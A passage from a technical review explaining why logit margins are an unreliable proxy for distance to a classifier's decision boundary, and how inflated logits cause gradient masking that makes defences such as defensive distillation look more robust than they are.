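The raw size of the logits can still be informative within one network. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the negative free energy, which in its simplest form is $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, a smoothed version of the largest logit. In one example, a network had almost the same confidence on two CIFAR-100 images, 1.0 and 0.998, but it classified the first correctly and ranked the true class of the second only 27th. The negative free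 energy was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second, so it distinguished them much more clearly than confidence did. It measures how familiar or difficult an input is for the network, but it contains no information about how far the input would have to move to change the label.

### Why multiplying the logits leaves the distance unchanged

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same constant $c > 0$ gives new logits $z'_k(x) = c\,z_k(x)$ for every class $k$ and input $x$.

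The order of the logits stays the same, because $c z_i > c z_j$ exactly when $z_i > z_j$. The new classifier therefore makes the same prediction as the old one at every input. Its two highest logits also tie at the same inputs, so the decision boundary does not change.

The boundary distance $d_p(x)$ depends on the network only through its predictions $\hat y$, which have not changed, so the distance does not change in any norm. Robust accuracy also stays the same at every ε.

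Multiplying the logits by $c > 0$ changes the logit margin from $\phi(x)$ to $c\,\phi(x)$ and its gradient, wherever it exists, to $c\,\nabla\phi(x)$. For any two inputs, $|c\phi(x) - c\phi(x')| = c\,|\phi(x) - \phi(x')|$, so the smallest Lipschitz constant of the margin becomes $cL$ instead of $L$. Because the margin and its steepness scale by the same factor, the distance to the decision boundary stays the same. Dividing by a temperature $T$ is the case $c = 1/T$.

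Model A, with $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, shows this at the point (1, 1). With $c = 10$ its logit difference becomes $30x_1 + 40x_2 - 50$. Compare it with model B, whose logit difference is $g(x) = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 - 0.2$:

| Model | Logit gap at (1, 1) | Confidence | Gradient length | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.881 | 5 | 0.4 |
| A, logits × 10 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 50 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.769 | 1 | 1.2 |

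Model B has a smaller logit margin and lower confidence than Model A, but its boundary is three times as far from the input. The two boundaries are parallel lines, and the nearest point on Model B's boundary is (0.28, 0.04).

Averaging over a dataset doesn't remove the effect of the scaling, because the mean and the standard deviation of the logit margins both grow by the factor $c$. This makes comparisons of logit margins between models unreliable. Within one model, the scaling doesn't change which inputs have larger logit margins than others, so those comparisons still hold.

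Some published methods do not account for this. *FaiR-N* (Sharma, Gee and colleagues, 2020) trains networks to make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, and defines robustness as the average distance of the data points from the boundary. It replaces that distance with the raw logit gap $|z_0 - z_1|$ to avoid the second derivatives that come with the first-order estimate. The paper justifies this with a proof that the gap's gradient has a length of about 1 near the boundary, but the proof uses the slope of softmax with respect to the logits in place of the slope with respect to the input. Model A is a counterexample, since its gap has a gradient of length 5 everywhere.

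The robustness term is the reciprocal of the average gap, so training can improve it by scaling up the logits without moving the boundary. The method also aims to equalise the average distance to the boundary across two groups of rejected applicants, and Sharma and colleagues checked that result separately using distances in input space.

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) compares training methods by histograms of their logit margins. It explains that robustness requires large logit margins or small Lipschitz constants, but it uses only the margins as its metric. The comparison is sound only if the networks have similar Lipschitz constants.

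### What a logit margin does guarantee

The logit margin is the right quantity when the disturbance acts on the logits themselves. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) studies networks whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits to save memory, which shifts the logits slightly. If no logit moves by more than η and the true class leads by more than 2η, the prediction stays correct. A correct prediction with logits of (3, 0) therefore stays correct under any shift of less than 1.5 per logit, but one with logits of (100, 99) is only guaranteed to stay correct under shifts of less than 0.5.

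On CIFAR-10, rounding the weights to 6 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points but changed 5.3% of the decisions on held-out images. It changed 24.5% of the decisions on images with small logit margins, so those images were more fragile under weight rounding.

*Caliber* measures its noise relative to the logit margin for a similar reason. The noise is added directly to the logits, and a ResNet-50 may have logit margins ten times as large as those of a lightweight MobileNetV2 on the same CIFAR-10 images. Noise of a given size would then change far fewer of the ResNet's predictions. But larger logits alone don't protect against changes to the image, because multiplying the logits also multiplies the effect of those changes.

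### A factor that varies with the input

The factor can also depend on the input, so that $z'_k(x) = c(x)\,z_k(x)$ with $c(x) > 0$ everywhere. The logits keep their order at each input, so the predictions, the boundary and the distances are again unchanged. But two inputs may have different factors, so the scaling can change their ranking by logit margin, even within one model.

Apply the factor $c(x) = 1/(1 + g(x)^2)$ to model A:

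| Point | True ℓ2 distance | Logit gap before | Logit gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 2 | 0.40 |
| (2, 2) | 1.8 | 9 | 0.11 |

The point farther from the boundary now has the smaller gap. The new gap, $|g|/(1+g^2)$, falls as $|g|$ rises above 1, so the ranking is reversed among all points more than 0.2 from the boundary. The factor is smooth and cannot be detected from the predictions.

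With the same construction, we can choose a smooth positive factor that gives each input in a finite test set any positive logit margin, provided none of the inputs is on the boundary. We therefore cannot infer anything about distances from logit margins without a further assumption about how the network behaves between inputs. Trained networks may well satisfy such an assumption, but whether they do has to be measured.

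Such factors also occur in practice. *MixedNUTS* (2024), which combines the outputs of several classifiers, normalises the logits of each input by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This cancels any constant factor $c$ but introduces one that depends on the input. In the paper's example, the logits (0.9, 1, 1.1) and (−2, 1, 1.1) both have a margin of 0.1. After normalisation the margins are 1.22 and 0.07, because the −2 makes the second standard deviation much larger.

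Normalising the logits may be useful for the method's purpose. *MixedNUTS* argues that two classes compete closely more often when the prediction is wrong, so normalisation should make wrong predictions less confident than right ones. The normalised logits are a dubious guide to distance, however, because the standard deviation they are divided by depends on classes that may have no part in the nearest boundary. On ImageNet, the method computes the mean and standard deviation from only the top 250 of the 1,000 classes because the others add noise.

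### Why training makes logits grow

For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on a training example with logit margin $m$ (true class minus the other) is

$$\ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

If model A classifies (1, 1) correctly, its loss there is 0.127. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces this to about 0.000000002. If the label were the other class, the margin would be −2 and the same multiplication would raise the loss from 2.13 to 20. Scaling up the logits therefore lowers the loss on correctly classified examples and raises it on errors.

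Training data is separable for a network if some setting of its weights classifies every example correctly. Once training reaches such a setting, scaling up the logits lowers the loss on every example, so no finite scale minimizes the loss. Held-out data usually includes some misclassified examples, and very large logits raise the loss on those. This is why a temperature fitted on held-out data, as in the calibration work of Guo and colleagues, can correct overconfidence that comes from minimizing the training loss.

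*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* proves that if the training set contains at least two different labels and all input values lie between 0 and 1, the logit function that minimises softmax cross-entropy has no finite Lipschitz constant. This is because the optimal logits are infinitely large, and the class with the largest logit has to change between two training inputs that are a finite distance apart.

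Growth of the logits and movement of the boundary are separate effects of training. Xu and colleagues derived a formula for the speed at which the boundary moves away from an input $x$ as training proceeds. If $\hat x$ is the nearest boundary point and $\phi_y$ the logit margin of the true class, the speed is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,d_p(x) = \frac{1}{\|\nabla_x \phi_y(\hat x)\|_q}\,\frac{\partial \phi_y(\hat x)}{\partial t}$$

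The last factor is the rate at which training changes the margin at $\hat x$, with $\hat x$ held fixed. Pure scaling multiplies $\phi_y(\hat x)$ by a constant, but since $\phi_y(\hat x)$ is zero, the boundary doesn't move.

Training usually does both at once. Elsayed and colleagues cite a proof by Soudry and colleagues that, for linear classifiers on separable data, training on cross-entropy eventually leads to the boundary with the largest margin. The weights grow only logarithmically with the number of steps, so the boundary approaches this position very slowly.

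Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) proved in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that the same slowness can occur in a nonlinear network. Their network has one input and two ReLU units, and the training set is the points −1 and +1 with opposite labels. The best possible boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. They used the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves almost exactly like cross-entropy when $m$ is large.

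Their update rules are simple enough to follow for a particular start. With input weights of 1.5 and −0.5, biases of zero and a step size of 0.05, training proceeds as follows:

| Training steps | Logit at +1 | Distance from +1 to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 6.2 | 0.93 |
| 100 million | 15.4 | 0.97 |

During the first 200 steps the logit rises while the distance falls. After that both rise, but between 10,000 and 100 million steps the logit grows by a factor of 2.5 and the distance by only 4%. Smorodinsky and colleagues showed more generally that, for almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5, the shortfall from the best distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Halving the shortfall therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

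They expect larger networks to be no faster, because a larger network could contain this small one. That is plausible, but they haven't proved it. They also cite cases in which gradient training provably ends at a boundary that is not the most robust, so even unlimited training may not solve the problem.

*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* cites an observation by Shafahi and colleagues that adversarial training reduces the norm of the logits while increasing robustness. Among trained networks, then, small logits may go with large distances to the decision boundary. But small logits do not cause the large distances, because dividing an ordinary network's logits by 10 also makes them small without moving the boundary.

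### Distances in a hidden layer

One way to avoid the logits is to measure distance between features $h(x)$, the inputs to the network's last layer. In most classifiers this layer is linear, with a weight vector $w_k$ for each class, so the linear formula is exact in feature space. The distance from $h(x)$ to the boundary with a rival class is the logit gap divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

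Multiplying the last layer by $c$ scales both parts of this ratio equally, so the ratio stays the same. But rescaling two consecutive layers can still inflate this distance. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. We can therefore multiply the weights and biases of one layer by $a > 0$ and divide the weights of the next layer by $a$ without changing the logits. Every distance in the space of activations between these two layers becomes $a$ times as long.

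For example, suppose that the inputs of model A are positive and a hidden layer multiplies them by 10, so that $h = (10x_1, 10x_2)$. The last layer then needs weights 0.3 and 0.4 to give the same logit difference, $0.3h_1 + 0.4h_2 - 5$. At (1, 1) the logit gap is still 2 and the input distance is still 0.4, but the distance in the hidden layer is 2/0.5 = 4. The nearest boundary point in feature space also may not correspond to any real input.

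Feature distance would track input distance if the layers that compute the features locally preserved distances up to a constant factor κ, at least in the directions that lead straight to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues offer this condition as a hypothesis about when logit margins rank inputs correctly. A finite Lipschitz constant for these layers is not enough, because it only limits how much they can stretch distances. The layers could still compress distances around one input far more than around another.

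Medical imaging supplies an example of how much distance scales can differ between networks. Pathology foundation models turn images of tissue into embeddings, lists of numbers that later classifiers use as their input. Hospitals stain and scan tissue in different ways, and a good embedding should group samples by disease rather than by hospital. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, developed a score for this called CRoMa:

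$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{same}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ is a sample's mean distance to the five nearest samples with the same diagnosis from a different hospital, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is its mean distance to the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. A positive score means the diagnosis matters more than the hospital. Multiplying all distances by a constant leaves the score unchanged.

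They applied it to four encoders, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals. To test whether the score predicts real failures, they also trained simple classifiers on the embeddings, using training data in which the hospital was an increasingly reliable clue to the diagnosis. The last column of the table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that the classifiers lost on samples from the same two hospitals, averaged over this range of reliability.

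| Encoder | Typical embedding distance | Median CRoMa | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | 0.80 | slightly negative | 6.5% |
| PRISM | 0.14 | 0.26 | 7.8% |
| TITAN | 0.13 | −0.30 | 18.9% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.010 | −0.41 | 24.5% |

The largest typical distance is 80 times the smallest. PRISM and TITAN have almost the same distances, but their scores have opposite signs and TITAN's classifiers lost more than twice as much accuracy as PRISM's. MOOZY's distances are nearly six times PRISM's, but their classifiers lost similar amounts of accuracy. Differences in raw distance therefore mostly reflect the geometry of the embeddings rather than robustness.

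Grisi and colleagues go further and call robustness unrelated to the raw distances. They compared only four encoders, which is too few to support that claim. Ranking the encoders by distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy lost, and the same order as ranking them by CRoMa except that MOOZY and PRISM swap places. The case against raw distances is that their sizes are far out of proportion to the differences in robustness.

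The scale differences also remained after Grisi and colleagues normalised every embedding to length 1 and measured distance by angle, so the factor of 80 comes from how tightly each encoder clusters its embeddings. CRoMa removes this factor by taking a ratio, but it isn't a boundary distance either, because it doesn't measure how much an image would have to change.

### Dividing out the scale

There are four common ways to normalise a logit margin. All of them cancel a constant factor $c$, but they produce different quantities:

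| Divisor | Cancels a factor $c(x)$ that varies with the input? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at the input | Only close to the boundary | Estimate of input distance, possibly too long or too short |
| Lipschitz constant of the margin | No | Lower bound on input distance, often much too short |
| Norm of the last-layer weight difference | No | Exact distance in feature space |
| Another logit gap | Yes | A ratio with no unit of distance |

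The gradient norm gives the first-order estimate that Elsayed and colleagues used. When the factor $c(x)$ varies, the gradient of $c(x)g(x)$ is $c\,\nabla g + g\,\nabla c$. The second term vanishes on the boundary, where $g = 0$, but can be large elsewhere. For the rescaled version of model A above, the estimate is 0.67 instead of 0.4 at (1, 1), and 1.85 instead of 1.8 at (2, 2). The ranking is right again, but the estimate at (1, 1) is two-thirds too large.

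The Lipschitz constant gives a valid bound under any scaling, provided the constant is computed for the rescaled network, but the bound may become very weak. The rescaled version of model A has the same Lipschitz constant as the original but much smaller gaps, so the bound drops to 0.08 at (1, 1) and 0.022 at (2, 2). Both bounds are valid, but they rank the two points in the wrong order.

This divisor is useful mainly for its guarantee, which has uses beyond certifying a single image. An attacker who changes an image's label by moving the image at most ε must cross the boundary, so the altered image has a logit margin of at most $L\varepsilon$. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this to detect adversarial images by their small margins. Multiplying the logits by $c$ multiplies both the margin and the threshold by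 $c$, so rescaling does not affect the detector.

Dividing by the Lipschitz constant during training can also stop a network from reducing its loss by inflating the logits. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) does this inside the loss function. Multiplying the logits by 10 then leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant also grows tenfold, so training has to move the boundary to reduce the loss. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), Tsuzuku and colleagues had earlier adjusted the margin against each rival class during training, also to guarantee a minimum distance.

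Dividing by another logit gap is the cheapest remedy, as it needs nothing except the logits. The best-known version is the difference of logits ratio, which *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) lists among the loss functions for attacks. Leaving out its minus sign, it is

$$\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For a correct prediction, the ratio lies between 0 and 1. It cancels even a factor that varies from input to input, because both gaps belong to the same input, and in this respect it removes scale more thoroughly than any of the other three divisors.

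The ratio is also the least informative about distance. In the example with cat, dog and truck, the dog logit at (1, 1) is 2 below the cat logit and the truck logit is 3 below it, so the ratio is 2/3. The nearest boundary is 0.3 away. Another network could have the same three logits at that point, and therefore the same ratio, but slopes ten times as steep. Its nearest boundary would then be 0.03 away.

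Dividing every margin by the model's median margin, as *Caliber* does to set its noise level, has a similar limitation. The median normalised margin is then 1 for every model, so it can't show which model is more robust. Both methods leave out how quickly the logits change as the input moves, which can't be determined from the logits at a single input.

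## How extreme logits make a classifier look more robust than it is

Multiplying a network's logits by a constant can't change the distance to the decision boundary, but it can distort estimates of that distance. Many attacks follow the gradient of a loss that depends on the scale of the logits, and extreme logits can stop such an attack before it reaches the boundary. The attack then returns a perturbation that is longer than necessary, or none, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

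### How the gradient vanishes

Take two classes with logit difference $g(x)$, and let $p$ be the probability of the true class, here the positive one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss $\ln(1+e^{-g})$ with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x g$$

An attack steps along this gradient to raise the loss, which lowers $g$. The factor $1-p$ is the probability left for the wrong class, so the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more certain. This effect is called softmax saturation. If we multiply the logits by $c$, the gradient of the logit difference grows in proportion to $c$, but $1-p$ falls exponentially. For model A at (1, 1):

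| Logits | Logit gap | $1-p$ | Length of $\nabla g$ | Length of loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.60 |
| × 10 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 50 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| × 100 | 200 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 500 | 7 × 10⁻⁸⁵ |

Most networks run in single precision, a 32-bit number format whose smallest positive value is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the last gradient as zero.

Suppose someone tests the point (1, 1) using projected gradient descent with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The boundary is 0.4 away, so an adversarial perturbation exists, and the attack finds it for the original model. When the logits are multiplied by 100, the first gradient is zero and the point never moves, so the model appears robust at 0.5. A random starting point could let the attack succeed if it landed within about 0.2 of the boundary, where the gradient does not round to zero. That may happen with two inputs, but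 random changes to a picture with 3,072 inputs rarely move the logits far enough.

This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial perturbations exist but the gradients don't lead an attack to them.

### When normalising the gradient helps

The step size in projected gradient descent usually does not depend on the length of the gradient. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attack uses only the sign of each entry, and in the ℓ2 norm it divides the gradient by its length. Multiplying model A's logits by 10 leaves the normalised step unchanged. Only an attack whose step size depends on the length of the gradient would slow down.

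Normalising the gradient no longer helps once it has rounded to zero, because a zero gradient has no sign or direction. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, gives this as the reason that even sign-based attacks fail on networks with very large logits.

Networks with one logit per class can run into trouble earlier. Their loss gradient is

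$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k$$

In single precision, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the logit margin exceeds about 17, and the first term becomes zero. The other terms can remain nonzero until the logit gaps reach about 100. Between these two points, the attack uses a gradient with terms for raising the rival logits but none for lowering the true one. Normalising this gradient keeps its direction, which may be wrong.

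Scale also affects the direction even with exact arithmetic. Large logits put nearly all the weight on the runner-up, even if another class has the nearest boundary. Tiny logits weight all the rivals almost equally.

Croce and Hein showed the effect of logit scale on a published CIFAR-10 network. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Simply dividing the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. On the full test set, an improved attack that still used cross-entropy left the network with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. The full AutoAttack ensemble reduced accuracy to 40.22%.

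### Defensive distillation and logit pairing

Defensive distillation was the best-known defence to benefit from this error. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network at a high temperature and used its output probabilities as labels for a second network of the same design. They trained the second network at the same temperature but ran it at temperature 1. This reduced the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

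Papernot and colleagues attributed the result to a smoother network, whose gradients were smaller by a factor of up to 10³⁰. But saturation can shrink gradients that much without any smoothing, because a logit margin of 69 makes $1-p$ about 10⁻³⁰.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that distillation had made the logits larger. Training at temperature 100 divides the logits by 100 before softmax, so the network learns larger logits to compensate, and they stay large when the temperature is set back to 1. The mean ℓ1 norm of the logits was 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for a distilled one. When Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the training temperature during the attack and made two other small changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images.

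*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced attacks based on logit margins, which found adversarial perturbations for every image tested on distilled networks. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and mean distance to the adversarial examples was −0.05.

The CIFAR-10 results are less clear-cut. The mean ℓ2 perturbation needed to reach the easiest wrong class was 0.36 for the distilled network and 0.17 for the ordinary one. Carlini and Wagner describe the benefit of distillation as marginal, which seems to understate a doubling, although the perturbations may also have been longer because the search was harder. They also couldn't explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by the temperature. Still, the near-immunity suggested by the first tests was gone, and *Extending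 Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method.

Logit pairing had a similar history. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits to pairs of images, such as a clean image and its attacked version. They reported that accuracy on ImageNet under projected gradient descent rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that two related methods, pairing clean images and penalising large logits, made the loss surface harder to search without making the network robust. It also found that pairing clean and attacked images added little to ordinary adversarial training. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes another re-evaluation, in which projected gradient descent overcame the defence when run for enough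 steps.

Scale is only part of the explanation here, because the re-evaluations also found bumpy loss surfaces. Scale had a more direct role in a later defence that weighted some training images more heavily than others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found that multiplying the defended network's logits by a suitable constant during the attack restored useful gradients.

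### Extreme miscalibration in text classifiers

The same error affects attacks that don't compute gradients. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) mainly tested DeBERTa, a language model, on labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They found the same trends with two other models and on datasets of news topics and emotions in tweets. They ran four standard attacks: BAE, TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters.

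They first took an ordinary classifier and divided its logits by a very small temperature at test time. This raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% without changing any prediction. They also examined DDi, a form of adversarial training that produced overconfident networks by accident, because of a step that normalises gradients during training. To remove the overconfidence, they fitted a temperature on held-out data, ran the attacks on the calibrated network, and then tested the resulting texts on the original network. The table gives accuracy under each attack:

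| Classifier | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary, made overconfident | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| The same, after calibration | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| DDi training | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| The same, after calibration | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

The networks in the first two rows make identical predictions on every possible text, but accuracy under three of the attacks roughly tripled. After calibration, at most 1.5 points of the gain remained. DDi training kept an advantage of 0.4 to 2.8 points over the ordinary classifier.

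Extreme logits can make word-replacement attacks fail because these attacks use the predicted probability to judge which changes are promising. If every small edit leaves the probability at almost exactly 1, the attack has little information for choosing among them.

Very low confidence causes a similar problem. When Raina and colleagues flattened the probabilities to almost exactly 50%, accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Ordinary calibration, which fits a temperature to clean data, lowered it only to 31.5%, while choosing the temperature that made the attack most effective lowered it to 22.0%. Ordinary calibration is therefore a useful check, but it can miss part of the false gain in robustness.

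Raina and colleagues also claim that training at a high temperature has a real benefit. At a training temperature of 200, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 21.1% to 35.2% even after calibration, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. They suggest that training pushes the logits apart and so increases the distance to the boundary in logit space. That explanation is weak, because a larger distance between logits need not mean a larger distance between inputs. The calibrated results are better evidence of a benefit, though they come from only a few heuristic attacks.

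### A loss that ignores scale

For images, a more direct remedy is to give the attack a loss that does not depend on logit scale. Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss for this purpose, and AutoAttack uses a version of it. The DLR loss is the negative of the true class's logit margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which is the ratio from the previous section with its minus sign restored. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the margin nor the gap, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes both by the same factor, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. Logits of (2, 1, 0), (200, 100, 0) and (1002, 1001, 1000) all give a loss of −0.5 when the first class is correct. The cross-entropy loss is 0.41 for the first and third sets but about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for the second.

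The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, the loss would be −1 for every correct prediction and its gradient would be zero. The loss therefore requires at least three classes.

Using the negative logit margin as the loss also avoids saturation, because its gradient has no factor of $1-p$. This loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could cause numerical problems. In Croce and Hein's comparison on networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, attacks with the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks with the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points lower.

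A scale-free loss can still lead an attack away from the decision boundary. In the earlier example with cat, dog and truck, the DLR loss at (1, 1) is −2/3, which is minus the gap to dog divided by the gap to truck. Moving towards the boundary closes the gap to truck twice as fast as the gap to dog, so the ratio rises and the loss falls. An attack that raises the DLR loss therefore starts by moving away from the boundary, while one that raises cross-entropy starts by moving towards it. Trying each rival class separately reduces this risk, and AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss for up to nine rivals.

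Across 49 networks, accuracy under the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 percentage points higher than under the best attack for the same network. Under the cross-entropy attack, the gap reached 89 points. FAB, the minimum-norm attack described earlier, is also unaffected by logit scale. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* proves that shifting or rescaling the logits does not change FAB's output.

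### A recent claim for high training temperatures

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness*, report that training at a high temperature makes image classifiers strongly resistant to gradient-based untargeted attacks, meaning attacks that accept any wrong label. They trained networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, both within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

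| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Projected gradient descent | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

That network's robust accuracy is at most 37.32%, the accuracy it kept under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the 94.29% figure cannot be right. It would also have put ordinary training with one changed constant far ahead of the best adversarially trained networks in Bunzel's survey. Even 37.32% may be too high, because the same attack left 19.19% accuracy on the network trained at temperature 1, where projected gradient descent left none.

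Xuan and colleagues ran all their attacks at temperature 1, which probably weakens the attack gradients for a network trained at temperature 100, although they argue that it keeps the gradients from weakening. As with defensive distillation, training at temperature 100 encourages logits about 100 times as large, and running the network at temperature 1 doesn't scale them back down. The jump from 0.56% to 91.09% between training temperatures of 10 and 30 also fits a numerical threshold better than a decision boundary that moves steadily farther away.

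Another proposed explanation is that high temperatures place an image's features at similar distances from all the wrong classes, so an untargeted attack has no clear direction to follow. This may well make an adversarial example harder to find, but it doesn't move the decision boundary farther from the image.

The paper reports no attack with rescaled logits and no gradient-free attack. It discusses the DLR loss and FAB but excludes both on the grounds that they select a particular rival class and so are not truly untargeted. Xuan and colleagues concede that their networks do not resist targeted attacks. The networks are therefore not robust as measured by boundary distance, which counts any perturbation that changes the label, however the attacker chose the new label.

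Some of their other results don't depend on an attack's gradients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions rose from 72.53% at temperature 1 to 74.93% at temperature 30. This gain is small, but gradient masking could not have produced it. In a preliminary test with adversarial training, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 42.63% to 49.16%. That improvement is plausible but needs the same checks as the main result.

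### Checks for a scale error

The simplest check is to divide the logits by several constants, both larger and smaller than 1, and measure the distances again. The true distances cannot change, so any difference is measurement error. The best estimate for each image is the shortest valid perturbation found with any of the constants.

A scale-free attack, such as FAB or one that uses the DLR loss, should then give similar distances. If it finds much shorter perturbations than a cross-entropy attack, the cross-entropy result is wrong. Researchers should compare the perturbations or the number of changed labels, not the losses the attacks reach. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves that, under both cross-entropy and the DLR loss, a classifier with almost no robust accuracy can have a lower worst-case loss than one with perfect robust accuracy.

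Neither check is enough if the gradients are useless for some other reason. One network in Croce and Hein's tests had a discontinuous output, and FAB found no adversarial perturbations for it, leaving accuracy at 79.28%. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, reduced accuracy to 20.44% without using gradients. Square Attack is weaker than a good gradient attack on most image networks, so if it does better, that is a strong sign that the gradient attack has failed. A gradient-free search should compare logits, because one that compares probabilities can fail in the same way as the text attacks.

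These checks are especially important in studies that compare boundary distances with logit margins. Saturation is worst for inputs with large margins, so a cross-entropy attack may overestimate their distances the most. The logit margin could then appear to predict distance even if the true distances were unrelated to it.

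## When the logit margin can stand in for distance

Logit margins could replace boundary distances for ranking inputs within a single network, where the images with the smallest margins would be treated as the most fragile. They could also be used to compare networks, where the one with the larger average margin would be treated as more robust. Multiplying one network's logits by a positive constant can reverse the comparison between networks but doesn't change the ranking of inputs within a network, so the two uses need separate evidence.

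### Why a small gap might mark a fragile input

Ngnawé and colleagues start from the distance in feature space to the boundary with each rival class, which is the logit gap divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' last-layer weights. If that norm has the same value $C$ for every pair of classes, the nearest boundary is the one with the runner-up, and its distance is the logit margin divided by $C$. If the earlier layers also preserve distances up to the factor κ, as hypothesized above, the distance in input space is κ/C times the logit margin, so the distance and the margin rank all inputs identically.

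Real networks satisfy these conditions only roughly, but their logit margins can still rank inputs correctly when the distances differ enough. Suppose every input's logit margin is between $\ell$ and $L$ times its boundary distance. If two inputs have distances $d_1 < d_2$, the first has a margin of at most $L d_1$ and the second has a margin of at least $\ell d_2$. The margins therefore rank the two correctly whenever $d_2/d_1 > L/\ell$. If $L/\ell = 1.5$, the margins always rank inputs at distances 0.02 and 0.04 correctly, but they might misrank inputs at 0.03 and 0.04.

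A Lipschitz constant $L$ only limits how large the margin can be at a given distance, so it doesn't guarantee that margins rank images correctly by distance, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out. If $L = 100$, images 0.02 and 0.04 from the boundary have margins of at most 2 and 4. Their margins could then be 1.5 and 1, which would give the closer image the larger margin.

### Margin consistency

Write $d(x)$ for the boundary distance and $\phi(x)$ for the logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs,

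$$d(x_1) \le d(x_2) \iff \phi(x_1) \le \phi(x_2)$$

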